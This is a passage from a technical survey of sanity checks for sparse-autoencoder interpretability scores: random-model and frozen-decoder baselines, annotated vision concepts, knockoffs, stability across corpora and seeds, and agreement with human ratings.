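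| Model | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

The paper attributes the part of the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input vectors that survive random weights. The larger gap may arise because an SAE adapts to whatever model it is trained on, so it can learn the directions in a random model that carry single words. But the two studies use different scores, so their gaps aren't directly comparable.

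### The case that random-model features are truly interpretable

Heap and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that a random network still preserves real structure from its input text. If a feature fires on "trainers", an explanation that describes it that way is correct and should score highly.

This reply is right about what explanation scores measure, but it doesn't support the further claim that a high average score shows an SAE has found what the model learned in training. A pipeline for searching text could reasonably use features from a random model, but studying how a trained model represents deception requires features that a random model would lack.

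The result also leaves open whether SAEs capture information in trained models that they don't find in random ones. Heap and colleagues say this is possible, but that the average score doesn't show whether it has happened.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained language model and restricts the SAE instead. It compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines.

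In the *frozen-decoder* baseline, the decoder directions are fixed random vectors, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. The *soft-frozen* baseline lets each decoder direction move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. In the *frozen-encoder* baseline, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so each feature responds to a random projection of the activations. Training adjusts only the feature's threshold and decoder direction.

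Korznikov and colleagues trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for the main results. Each SAE had 73,728 features. To measure interpretability, they sampled 200 features per SAE. For each feature, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 top examples, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random sequences. In the paper's main comparison, accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

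The table shows three other measures for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 features active per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as sentiment or profession, from the single most relevant feature. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

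| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's other headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, each use the baseline that scored best on that measure. The frozen decoder did best on probing but poorly on editing, the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both.

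The frozen encoder baseline, in which the features' firing patterns are random, did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gets 0.5. This shows that explanation scores fall when the encoder can't learn. The frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines scored well partly because they don't restrict the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, and this is what an explanation describes.

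### What the remaining gaps show

How much a gap of 0.03 matters depends on the range of possible scores. An accuracy of 0.87 means 13 errors per 100 sequences, against 10 for the trained SAE, so the baseline makes 30% more errors. The test also uses random negatives, so most scores are high and a better SAE has little room to score higher. A test with hard negatives might produce a larger gap.

The editing score has a similar problem at the bottom of its range. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The scores are close because neither SAE edited facts well. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen-decoder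 SAE scored 0.55, which is much closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained SAE's score.

The gaps also vary by layer. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.81 on probing and the best baseline 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random starts. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to detect small differences, so the other comparisons don't show that the trained SAEs and the baselines were equal. The interpretability scores come from single runs and had no significance test.

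The trained SAEs usually did better, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that their features are no better than random ones. It supports the narrower conclusion that a score of 0.90 isn't enough to validate a dictionary if a restricted one gets 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and examining the gap on each measure separately.

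### Whether a soft-frozen dictionary is random enough

Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE most closely, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn almost nothing about individual concepts. They calculate a probability of less than $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 allowed regions contains a given concept's direction.

That calculation rules out a cosine similarity of 1 to the concept, but a direction can be useful without matching perfectly. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the constraint allows the SAE to learn

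$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a concept's direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to $r$, so the SAE can choose $u$ to be very close to it. The feature would then have a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept, which is far above chance.

The experiments suggest this freedom matters for some measures. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit and got these results for BatchTopK SAEs. The fourth column gives the highest similarity a feature can reach with a concept at right angles to its starting direction, calculated as above. The last row uses the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

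| Required similarity to start | Explained variance | Probing | Learnable similarity | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing are stable from 0.80 to 0.95. But editing drops sharply when the decoder is fully frozen, which suggests that the small learned part of each direction accounted for much of the editing performance. Probing doesn't drop, so the fully frozen decoder supports the same conclusion for probing and isn't open to that objection.

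They chose the limit of 0.8 after observing that the decoder directions of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE change little early in training. After 10% of training, the directions typically still had a similarity of about 0.8 to their starting points, and the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They take this as a sign that SAEs reconstruct activations by making small adjustments to random directions. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore resemble an ordinary SAE that stopped training early. It is a good test of whether a high score requires large changes in direction, but not of what a random dictionary can achieve.

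Even the frozen decoder can contain some information about the model. For the main comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. This made the decoder less random, but it also made it a stronger baseline by raising its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

### Recovering concepts that are known in advance

Nobody knows the correct features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to some decoder direction was above 0.8.

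In the more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

Reconstruction can be good here even when recovery is poor, because activity is concentrated in the common directions. Under the paper's settings, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The rarest occur about three times per million examples. An SAE could therefore miss most concepts and lose little reconstruction quality, which is a concern for anyone looking for a rare but important feature.

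Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67% of the variance, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated concepts. But on real activations, the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK SAEs as to the other designs, so Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is specific to the synthetic setting.

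### Testing vision features against annotated concepts

Images that people have already labelled with concepts provide another partial answer key. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two such collections. CUB contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as belly colour, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 types of object.

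Their first measure, MATCHScore, treats each feature as on or off for each image and compares these values with the labels using F1. It can combine several features for one concept. Suppose ten images show a striped belly, and one feature fires on six of them and on no other images. Its F1 is 0.75. If a second feature fires on exactly the other four, the pair has an F1 of 1. The program keeps adding the feature that best covers the remaining images until F1 stops improving or it reaches a limit, usually three features.

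A match could still reflect something that merely accompanies the concept. In one example, the feature matched to "sports ball" had four top images that all related to tennis, but one of them contained no visible ball. The second measure, TAPAScore, tests for this with pairs of images that differ in one concept. An image-editing model changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, for instance, or removes an umbrella from a street scene. The score is

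$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched features are on, for the added and the removed concept. If features for the added concept switch on in a net 30% of pairs and those for the removed concept switch off in a net 20%, the score is $0.3 - (-0.2) = 0.5$.

Klotz and colleagues then computed these and three older measures for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and random activations.

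| Measure | What it tests | Result for the untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Whether features match annotated concepts | Falls clearly |
| TAPAScore | Whether matched features respond to edits | Falls to near zero |
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | Whether images that activate a feature are similar | Barely changes |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | Whether a trained predictor can link features to concepts | Barely changes on CUB, falls on COCO |
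| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | Rises |

People mostly agreed with MS in Pach and colleagues' user study, yet its average is nearly the same for a trained SAE and a random one. Klotz and colleagues note that MS was designed for single features, not averages, so the result is mainly evidence against using it to rank whole SAEs. The rise in CKNNA is plausibly due to random projections, which tend to preserve the distances between points even without training.

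Even MATCHScore needs a correction for chance. An untrained SAE's score grows with the number of features, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that happens to fit a label. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. If a small SAE scored 0.40 and its untrained version 0.25, its corrected score would be 0.15. A large SAE that scored 0.45, with an untrained version at 0.35, would have a higher raw score but a corrected score of only 0.10.

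The corrected score and TAPAScore can still disagree. For TopK SAEs on CUB, matches improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. An untrained SAE is an easier control to beat than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. Klotz and colleagues also didn't randomise the vision models themselves. The method only covers concepts that people have labelled, and errors in those labels lower the scores. For example, some images matched to "orange upperparts" show birds whose orange feathers are on the underside.

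### Knockoffs and the meaning of "real"

Searching a large dictionary for features related to a label can produce many chance matches. If none of 32,768 features were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 1,640 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of flagged features that are false positives.

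The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called its knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but the program creates them without using the labels, so they contain no extra information about sentiment. A classifier then receives both sets and learns a weight for every feature and every copy. For feature $j$, the comparison is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

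where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. A useful feature should have a large positive $W_j$. For a useless one, positive and negative values are equally likely, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The program selects features with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

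$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target share of false discoveries. With $q = 0.1$, a threshold $t$ passes if 50 features are above $t$ and 4 are below $-t$, since $(1+4)/50 = 0.1$.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activation in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 of them. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

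A feature counts as "real" here only if it helps to predict whether a review is positive, given the other 511 features. A feature that fires reliably on Arabic script would fail this test because the film reviews are in English, even though it may be a good feature. A feature that isn't selected may still be useful, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. If two features carry similar information about sentiment, the classifier may give most of the weight to one of them.

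The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 12 of these 129 selections are false. It also depends on the program imitating the distribution of the features correctly. Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian distribution, which is continuous and includes negative values, while SAE features are often exactly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation, and also that a feature's association with a label doesn't prove that it has a causal role in the model.

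A feature can pass the knockoff test even if the language model did not learn it. For example, a feature in a random network that fires on the word "terrible" would help to predict negative reviews, so it could pass. Running the test on an SAE for a randomised Pythia would show how many features pass when the language model has learned nothing.

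## Comparing results across datasets, samples and training runs

The checks so far mostly use one body of text, one sample of examples and one trained SAE. If an explanation or its score depends on any of these choices, a result from a single run may be weak evidence about the feature.

### One unit with several apparent meanings

The best-known example is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early Google language model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated single neurons, and directions that combine many neurons, in each of several corpora (bodies of text), including Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then looked for a pattern in each set of sentences. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one corpus and a different one in another, so someone who used only one corpus would have seen no sign of the other meanings.

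Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow slice of English. To see how a narrow corpus can mislead, suppose a unit's activation starts at 0 and increases by 1 if a sentence is about sport and by 1 if it is in the past tense. In a corpus of match reports, every sentence is about sport, so the sentences that activate the unit most differ from the rest only in tense, and the unit seems to mean "past tense". In a corpus of questions in the present tense, the same unit seems to mean "sport". Each explanation would score well on its own corpus and badly on the other.

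SAE features are supposed to be more specific than neurons, but they too can seem to represent different things on different datasets. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the same features separately on four corpora. For one feature of Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, the explanations were about headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly language. The paper presents this feature as an example of stability because the explanations' simulation scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. But the pipeline tested each explanation on the corpus it came from, which is the situation that misled people about BERT, so the scores don't show that any of the explanations would work on another corpus.

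Explanations can also differ without contradicting each other. For example, a feature in Pythia-160M got explanations about bacteria and diseases on three corpora and one about computer viruses on source code, but "infection" could cover both.

### Measuring how much a score depends on the feature

Van der Ben and colleagues used one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B for most of their experiments, with roughly 250 features in most of them. They measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (whether the strongest activations all fit the explanation), and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

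- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub
- the draw, which was one of five random samples of ten sequences from the feature's 100 most activating ones
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, which was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. To summarise the results, they use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

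$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in scores between features, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the pipeline changes. The ICC is 1 if no feature's score changes with the pipeline and about 0 if the differences between features are all noise.

Suppose the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance within a feature is 0.03. The ICC is $0.01/(0.01+0.03) = 0.25$. The features' underlying scores then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If one feature's underlying score is 0.1 higher than another's, a single run would put them in the right order only about 66% of the time (assuming normally distributed noise). Averaging over several runs divides the noise variance by the number of runs, so the ICC of the average would be 0.5 with three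 runs and 0.75 with nine.

Van der Ben and colleagues follow a guideline under which reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good above 0.75. The table gives their results, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
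| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to simulation and detection scores. The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made them look more alike than they were, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar values on Pythia (0.80 and 0.87). Using a new corpus or drawing a new sample changed the scores much more, and every ICC for these two changes is in the "poor" range.

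The results for draws are more worrying because the program's choice of ten examples doesn't reflect any property of the feature. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking the explanations for consistency therefore can't replace checking the scores.

### Some of the instability comes from the set-up

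Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICCs for simulation as a sign that feature rankings agree less than they would by chance. But their version of the ICC for draws also treats a shift in all features' scores as disagreement, and the scores shifted a lot between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score across the 239 features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the program had chosen examples independently for each feature, this average should have moved by only about 0.02. The averages on Apertus followed nearly the same pattern, so something about each draw must have affected every feature in both models. One possibility is that a reused random seed picked sequences at the same ranks for every feature, but the paper doesn't discuss the shift.

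A rough correction for the shared shift, based on the published averages and spreads, would raise the ICC for simulation from negative values to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which are still very low.

The tests were also small. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating sequences per feature, so one different answer changes the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation of the scores across features within a draw. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each kind. If all the noise came from the choice of test sequences, a test of that size would raise the detection ICC for draws from 0.18 to about 0.68 on Pythia, and from 0.07 to about 0.43 on Apertus. The low values therefore apply to small tests, and larger ones could be considerably more reliable.

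The fuzzing and simulation scores need particular caution. Fuzzing averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences for the ICC to detect. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, but the problem may be in their implementation, because fuzzing scored much higher in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. For simulation, the printed prompt is for one number per text, while the paper describes predictions for every token. If the prompt is accurate, the simulation results are for a different task from the one Bills and colleagues introduced.

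### Whether the same features come out on top

Someone who wants to study or steer with the ten best-explained features needs to know whether another run would select the same ten. Van der Ben and colleagues compare two top-$k$ lists, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The lift is the overlap between two lists of $k$ features divided by the overlap expected by chance, which is $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ features in total. With 190 features, two random lists of ten share about half a feature on average, and the chance overlap is 0.027.

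For simulation, the text of the paper gives a lift of 0.68 between the Pile and C4 on both models, which would mean the two top-ten lists shared fewer features than random lists would. In the detailed results, however, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia. The average for Apertus is 0.97, and both confidence intervals include 1. This suggests that top simulation scores on one corpus barely predict those on another, but it doesn't establish a separate figure for the Pile and C4. Detection was more consistent across corpora, with average lifts of 4.3 on Pythia and 9.2 on Apertus.

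A good ICC doesn't guarantee that the top features stay the same. When the explainer changed, detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75 but a lift of only 2.6 for the top ten. Ties are a likely reason. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features probably share a score near the cutoff, and small changes determine which ones make the top ten.

### Noise, too few examples, or a feature tied to one kind of text

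A low ICC across draws suggests that the score is noisy. A low ICC across corpora could also mean that a corpus contains too few examples of what the feature responds to, or that the feature behaves differently on different kinds of text. In the last case, the change in score reflects a real difference in the feature's behavior.

Repeating the test within each corpus helps distinguish a real difference between corpora from noise. Suppose a feature's detection score averages 0.85 over five draws from the Pile and 0.65 over five draws from GitHub. If the scores within each corpus have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the 0.20 difference is far too large to be noise. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the standard error is about 0.13, and the difference could easily be noise.

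The program can test whether there are too few examples by collecting more text and repeating the comparison. If agreement between corpora improves as the samples grow, the shortage of examples was at least part of the cause of the disagreement. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 320,000 tokens per corpus, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used, and only 121 of their 258 Pythia features had ten activating sequences in all four corpora.

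If a difference remains with plenty of examples, testing each explanation on the other corpora can show what kind of difference it is. For the Apertus feature with four explanations, if the explanation about headings also predicts activations on Wikipedia, it is probably right, and the Wikipedia explanation describes something that accompanies headings there. If each explanation predicts activations only on its own corpus, the feature either mixes concepts or has a broader meaning that none of the explanations captures. A new explanation written from examples of all four corpora could distinguish these two cases, because a feature with a broader meaning should have one description that works on every corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't run this cross-test.

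They argue instead that domain differences can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. But the Pile also includes code, academic papers and legal documents, so a feature could behave differently on the two. Their stronger evidence is that average scores did not generally differ more between less similar corpora, although one would expect them to if subject matter were the main cause.

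The similarity of the explanations is little help here. With this encoder, the four explanations of the Apertus feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, although they have almost nothing in common. Paraphrases averaged about 0.95.

### Why a stable average can hide unstable rankings

These results seem to conflict with Chanin's audit of *SAEBench*, in which the average explanation score varied by only 0.5% between runs. The variation was about the same (0.4%) for the three other SAEs he tested, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B.

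In fact, both can be true. In the earlier example, with a variance of 0.03 within each feature, one run gives an unreliable ranking. But if the noise is independent across 1,000 features, the standard deviation of their average is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03}{1000}} \approx 0.005$$

Features that score too high in one run cancel out those that score too low, so the average hardly moves even when the ranking changes completely. For detection on Apertus, for example, the averages in the five draws were all between 0.599 and 0.604, but the ICC was 0.07, and two top-ten lists overlapped about as much as random lists would (a lift of 0.99).

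Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all features together, such as the shift in the simulation scores between draws. A pipeline should therefore record each run's average as well as the ICC.

### How large a difference between two SAEs must be

Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for comparing two SAEs with one run each comes from the standard deviation between runs, $s$. At 95% confidence, it is

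$$t\,s\sqrt{2} = 2.78 \times 0.004 \times 1.41 \approx 0.016$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78, instead of the usual 1.96, because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs. Averaging three runs per SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.009, and averaging five would lower it to about 0.006. (The paper prints smaller multipliers for these cases, 1.6 and 1.0 times $s$, but its formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5.)

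The threshold of 0.016 accounts only for variation between seeds, which comes mainly from the choice of features and examples and any randomness in the language models' answers. It comes from one SAE, and Chanin warns that the standard deviation of a *SAEBench* test can differ by a factor of about two between SAEs. It also applies only when both SAEs are tested with the same corpus, explainer, scorer and prompt. In the experiments on Pythia by van der Ben and colleagues, changing only the corpus moved the average detection score from 0.655 to 0.688, a difference of about twice the threshold. Their test differs from *SAEBench*, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a difference of 0.02 between SAEs from two papers with different pipelines is weak evidence that one is better.

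Van der Ben and colleagues make the stronger claim that the pipeline accounts for more variation than the SAE's design does. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 50% of the variation to the draw, 38% to the corpus and only 2% to the design. This comparison is probably uneven, because they could track the same feature across draws and corpora but not across SAEs, which have different features. They could compare designs only through the overall distribution of scores. The shares for draws and corpora seem to include changes in individual features that would cancel out in an average.

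Choosing an SAE means comparing averages, which depend about as much on the design as on the corpus. The table shows the lowest and highest average on Pythia for each kind of change.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Draw | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| SAE design | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.68 |

This still supports their practical advice. Someone who compares two designs on different corpora can't tell which of the two changes caused the difference.

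Training is another source of variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starts, and scored them repeatedly during training. Only seven of the 34 measures showed differences between the versions that could be confidently separated from this background variation, and the explanation score was not one of them. A score that is very repeatable on one finished SAE can still fail to show which of several similar training recipes is better.

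Repeatability also doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE among its features, which makes each feature add the wrong vector to the reconstruction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, because it depends only on when features fire. (The audit's most negative findings are about two tests that don't use explanations. Both can give an SAE lower scores the longer it trains.)

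### Whether a feature returns when the SAE is retrained

Retraining an SAE on the same model and data from a different random initialization gives a different set of features. According to Chanin's summary, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such runs shared only about 30% of their features. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing that made the decoder directions match as closely as possible overall.

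An explanation of an SAE feature can be accurate even if the feature doesn't reappear in another training run. But the claim that "the model has a feature for X" should then be limited to that one SAE, at least until another run finds an equivalent feature.

Similar directions also don't guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they can fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this by removing features. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired features as Paulo and Belrose did. For each pair, Li removed the first feature's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the encoder's output, $\delta$. Li then removed the matched feature instead and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The error is

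$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose removal changes the output in the same direction but half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
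| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When the second SAE had fixed random decoder directions, no pair passed in 3,200 attempts per setting. In a control added after the main results, Li shuffled the matches among trained features, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. So chance is very unlikely to explain a pass. Explanation scores barely separate ordinary language-model SAEs from those with frozen random decoders. A test of this kind might separate them, but Li tested only image encoders.

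At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with high similarity in both encoder and decoder directions (above 0.7) failed. The reason is easier to see from what the two features add to the activations at the layer itself. Li calculates the error there as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations over all image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical ($c = 1$) and the strengths are equal ($r = 1$), but the activations have a similarity of only 0.8, the error is 0.4, and the pair would fail at the same limit of 0.25.

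This calculation is also a quick way to screen pairs. At layer 6 it added 0.01 seconds per pair, while the full test added about 1.1 seconds. It wrongly predicted the full test's result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but it did about as well on a new sample of features and new images (32 to 38 errors).

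Few features seem to fail because the second SAE splits them into several parts. When Li replaced each match with a combination of up to eight features from the second SAE, the number of passing pairs rose by at most five per setting. A weighted combination of all the features helped a little more, but still few additional pairs passed.

Li also checked whether features that pass the test keep their names in the other SAE. The labels covered 80 kinds of everyday object, and more than nine in ten features matched none of them well enough to get a name. When both features in a pair had names, the names nearly always agreed, even for pairs that failed the test (17 of 18 in the setting with the most names). This is too little data to be conclusive, but it suggests that two features can share a label and still have different effects. Someone who finds a feature with the right label in a new SAE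 should therefore test its effects again.

### A protocol for a cross-dataset check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a "Stability Check", which reruns the evaluation several times with one factor changed. They also propose a list of details that papers should report. The protocol below builds on both and adds the cross-test.

1. **Choose the text.** Use at least three corpora, two of them similar and one clearly different, with the same context length and the same treatment of special tokens.
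2. **Fix the features.** Select them at random before computing any scores, and use the same ones throughout. Report how many have enough activating examples in each corpus, since a comparison that drops the others covers only the more common features.
3. **Repeat within each corpus.** Set aside examples for the explainer, then draw about five separate test sets that cover the whole range of activation. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend starting with draws because they are the cheapest factor to vary. Their five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.
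4. **Test every explanation on every corpus.** Keep the scorer and prompt the same. With three corpora, each feature has nine combinations of explanation and test text.
5. **Measure stability.** Compute the average score in each run, the ICC across draws, the ICC across corpora and the overlap between top-$k$ lists. The Stability Check requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2.
6. **Retrain if the claim is about the model.** Train the SAE from at least two more random starts, match the features, and check that the matches fire on the same inputs and have the same effects.

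The required lift is lenient. With 190 features, two top-ten lists reach a lift of 2 if they share about one feature. That is enough to show that a ranking isn't random, but not to justify choosing ten particular features for further study. Sharing five of the ten would give a lift of about 9.5. Reports should therefore give the number of shared features as well as the lift.

The pattern of results then suggests what to do with a feature.

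| Across draws in one corpus | Explanations on other corpora | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores vary widely | Unclear | Noise or too few examples | Use larger tests or average more draws |
| Scores are stable | All of them work | The explanations agree in substance | Keep the clearest one |
| Scores are stable | One works everywhere, the others don't | The others describe their own corpus | Keep the one that works |
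| Scores are stable | Each works only on its own corpus | Mixed concepts, or a broader meaning | Write a new explanation from all the corpora |
| Scores are stable, but the feature rarely fires in one corpus | Can't be tested there | The feature is specific to some kinds of text | Name that kind of text in the explanation |

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the name, size and subject matter of the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the program selected them, the number of draws, the name and version of the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. They kept the scorer fixed and left it off the list, although they cite earlier work in which a smaller scorer gave lower scores. A report should also name the scorer and include the explainer and scorer prompts, the number of features tested and the number of SAE training runs.

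## How far automated scores agree with people

Researchers usually justify an automatic score by showing that it agrees with people, but they use "agreement" for three different comparisons. People can do the scorer's task themselves, which tests whether a language model is a fair substitute for a human reader. They can rate an explanation or a feature, which tests whether the score matches their judgment. Or they can write their own explanations, which tests whether careful human explanations score well. The results differ a lot between comparisons. For example, fuzzing scores follow human ratings fairly closely, but in one study, explanations written by experts got much lower fuzzing scores than automatically generated ones.

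### Ratings of an explanation, one window at a time

Paulo and colleagues showed people an explanation next to a window of text and asked whether the explanation was unrelated to the text, vaguely related, incomplete but present in the text, or a description of the tokens' activation. Each feature's human score is the average over at least five windows. The study covered 81 explanations and 700 windows. The table's last column gives approximate 95% ranges for a sample of 81.

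| Score | Rank correlation with people | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

The difference between fuzzing and detection could be due to chance, but the difference between fuzzing and embedding is too large to be. The correlations for fuzzing were only slightly lower in the user study by Mercorio and colleagues.

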